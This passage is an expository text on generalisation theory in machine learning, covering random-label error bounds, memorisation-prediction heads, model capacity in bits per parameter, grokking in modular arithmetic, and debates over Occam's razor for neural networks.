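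We want to conclude that the learned rule is right on at least 91% of new cases. This holds, apart from sampling error, if the rule fits the wrong labels it has seen at least as well as wrong labels it hasn't seen. Garg and colleagues prove this for empirical risk minimisation. Their proof holds the correctly labelled cases fixed and compares the learned rule with f, the rule that would be best if the sample of wrong labels were replaced by the whole source of such labels. The learned rule fits the sample at least as well as f does. Since f doesn't depend on that sample, it does about equally well on the sample and on the source. On the source, f does at least as well as the learned rule. The learned rule must therefore do at least as well on the sample as on the source.

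With n correctly labelled cases and m randomly labelled ones, the bound for two classes is:

**true error ≤ error on correct labels + (1 − 2e) + (√2·e + 2 + m/(2n)) × √(ln(4/δ)/m),**

where e is the error on the random labels. In the example the first two terms give 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. With 50,000 correct labels, 10,000 random ones and 95% confidence, the last term adds 0.058.

The quantity 1 − 2e also appears in the algorithm for R̂(H), where it is computed from the rule that fits the random labels best. Here it is computed from the rule the learner will use, which must also fit the correct labels. Garg and colleagues prove that this second value can't exceed the average Rademacher complexity by more than a sampling error. This is why the bound can be useful even if H can fit any labels. For a class with low complexity, the ordinary theorem may still be better, since its confidence term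 for 50,000 cases is only 0.018.

A deep network that fully minimised empirical risk would fit all the random labels and make the bound vacuous. But networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so stopping early can leave e close to one half. The proof doesn't cover networks stopped early. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent, under a stability condition. For deep networks, they assume that the rule fits the wrong labels in the sample at least as well as new wrong labels.

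The bound held in all their experiments. For a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, it predicted an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the actual figure was 88.0%. The table shows results with ten classes and one randomly labelled case for every five correctly labelled ones. The published predictions leave out the sampling term, which is 30.7 percentage points at 90% confidence, so the fourth column subtracts it.

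| Data | Network | Predicted accuracy | With the sampling term | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% |

The predictions follow the real accuracy quite well, but the guarantees are much weaker. They are still better than the 10% accuracy of guessing, which the ordinary theorem can't guarantee for these networks. Training with random labels also lowers accuracy; the ResNet reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 without them. Garg and colleagues don't recommend the method as a general replacement for held-out data. It makes most sense when labels are scarce and unlabelled cases are plentiful.

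### Predicting random labels on the side

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation while a network learns its real task. They give each training image a second, random label and attach an extra output layer, or *head*, trained to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the image. Errors on the random labels update only the head, so the rest of the network learns as it normally would.

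In one ImageNet experiment, each image had one of 100,000 random labels, so about 13 images shared each label. By the end of training, a head using the representations of a network trained on the true classes predicted roughly 70% of the random labels correctly. The head couldn't do this using an untrained network, or using the first layer of the trained network. Learning the true classes had therefore produced representations that also distinguished individual images.

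Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the head succeeded in memorising the random labels. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. When they reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, so that the head had nothing to memorise, the improvement in test accuracy disappeared. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, the penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy.

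Their explanation is that memorising helps when there are few examples of each kind. A new image may resemble a single unusual training image more than it resembles the rest of its class. If the network can't memorise that image, it has to rely on whatever the few examples have in common. The ImageNet results support this, since the penalty helped only when they trained on a large part of the data. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 arose because some test images are near-copies of training images. The penalty did less harm on a version without these duplicates.

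Becker and colleagues call the head's accuracy an empirical proxy for Rademacher complexity, but it differs from R̂(H) in several ways. R̂(H) measures how well the best rule in the class could fit random labels, while the head has to use a representation learned for another purpose. The head's accuracy also depends on its size and on the number of random labels, and it changes during training even though the set of rules the network could express stays the same. The penalty therefore doesn't lower R̂(H), and we can't put the 70% into the theorem to get a bound on the true error.

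The proxy carries some of the same information as training the whole network on random labels. When Becker and colleagues varied the width of a network on CIFAR-100, the head's accuracy correlated strongly with the accuracy from training the whole network.

### How many bits can a network store?

R̂(H) is the same for two networks that both fit every label in the sample. To compare them, we can keep adding random data until they no longer fit it all. Morris and colleagues did this for language models in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random sequences of tokens, the units of text the models process, and expressed each model's capacity in bits per parameter.

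*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapts the method to labels. If there are V equally likely labels, recording each one takes log₂V bits, which is 6.85 bits for 115 labels. A model that predicts the correct label with certainty saves all 6.85 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half saves 5.85. The total saved over all the cases is the amount the model has stored. For the paper's small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the largest stored amount grew by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

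A figure like this is a lower limit on what the network could store. Song and Ye define capacity as the most that a trained model stores on any random data set, but they could try only a limited range of data set sizes, and another size might give a higher value. A better training program might also find weights that store more. An estimate of R̂(H) with an imperfect search has the same one-sided error. An upper limit has to come from elsewhere. For example, if each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network can't store more than 32 bits per parameter.

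Song and Ye used the measurement to study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new cases correctly only much later. Their networks learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime p. They trained the networks on half of all possible problems, which is 6,328 problems for p = 113. Memorising the answers to these as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, about 55,000 parameters should be enough.

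Networks somewhat larger than the smallest that could memorise everything still learned the general rule without delay, so grokking did not begin as soon as there was room to memorise. Song and Ye therefore also measured how long each network took to memorise an equal amount of random data. This time depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the data filled, and was about 85 times as long at 50% as at 10%. Small networks memorise so slowly that they find the general rule first. Grokking begins at around the size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule.

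Across ten primes, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. Curves fitted to these results implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. There were five exceptions at primes between 173 and 191, and none at the three larger primes tested. So in these experiments, a network large enough to memorise the data did not necessarily do so. It is unknown whether this also holds for large networks and natural data.

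### Is Occam's razor still sound?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple hypotheses. Learning theory supports a version of it for hypothesis classes, but neural networks that can fit any labels and still predict well seem to be a counterexample. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines two ways of defending the razor.

One interpretation is that the old principle still holds. Under that principle, learners need to choose a simple class or trade some fit for simplicity if they want a guarantee, but learners without a guarantee won't necessarily fail. A network may do well without one because the kinds of functions it tends to learn happen to suit photographs.

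This defence is correct, but it makes the principle less useful. The principle can't explain why the networks succeed, and engineers who ignore it often get good results. Noisy labels make the difficulty worse. If even the best possible rule gets 10% of new cases wrong, a rule with no training errors has a gap of at least 10%, however large the sample. So no bound on the gap can shrink to zero for such a rule, although the classical theory would lead us to hope for this. Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the bounds become vacuous, because a bound of 12% would still be informative.

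The second defence applies the preference for simplicity to the individual rule instead of the class. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and several researchers suggest that training favours those that give simple rules, such as the smoothest rule or the one with the shortest description. Linear models are a clear example. If the weights start at zero and gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it finds the one with the shortest weight vector. A larger class may then help, because it may contain a simpler rule that fits.

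Sterkenburg and colleagues don't accept this as an explanation yet. A theorem connects the complexity of a class with the gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule. A rule's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Calling the preference for simple rules "Occam's razor" makes it sound like an established principle, but it is an assumption about which rules are likely to be accurate.

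Zhang and colleagues had already fit linear models of this kind to MNIST exactly, with a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the error fell by half, but the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. Small weights may matter when comparing rules that use the same inputs, but here they didn't predict which inputs would give the lower error.

Several things could justify the assumption. The world may be simple, though Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the preference may suit only some subjects, and researchers have to find out which. Photographs, for instance, have statistical regularities that deep networks may be good at exploiting, while other work suggests that the same preference suits data in tables poorly. Sterkenburg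 and colleagues don't choose between these explanations, and describe the debate as "far from settled".
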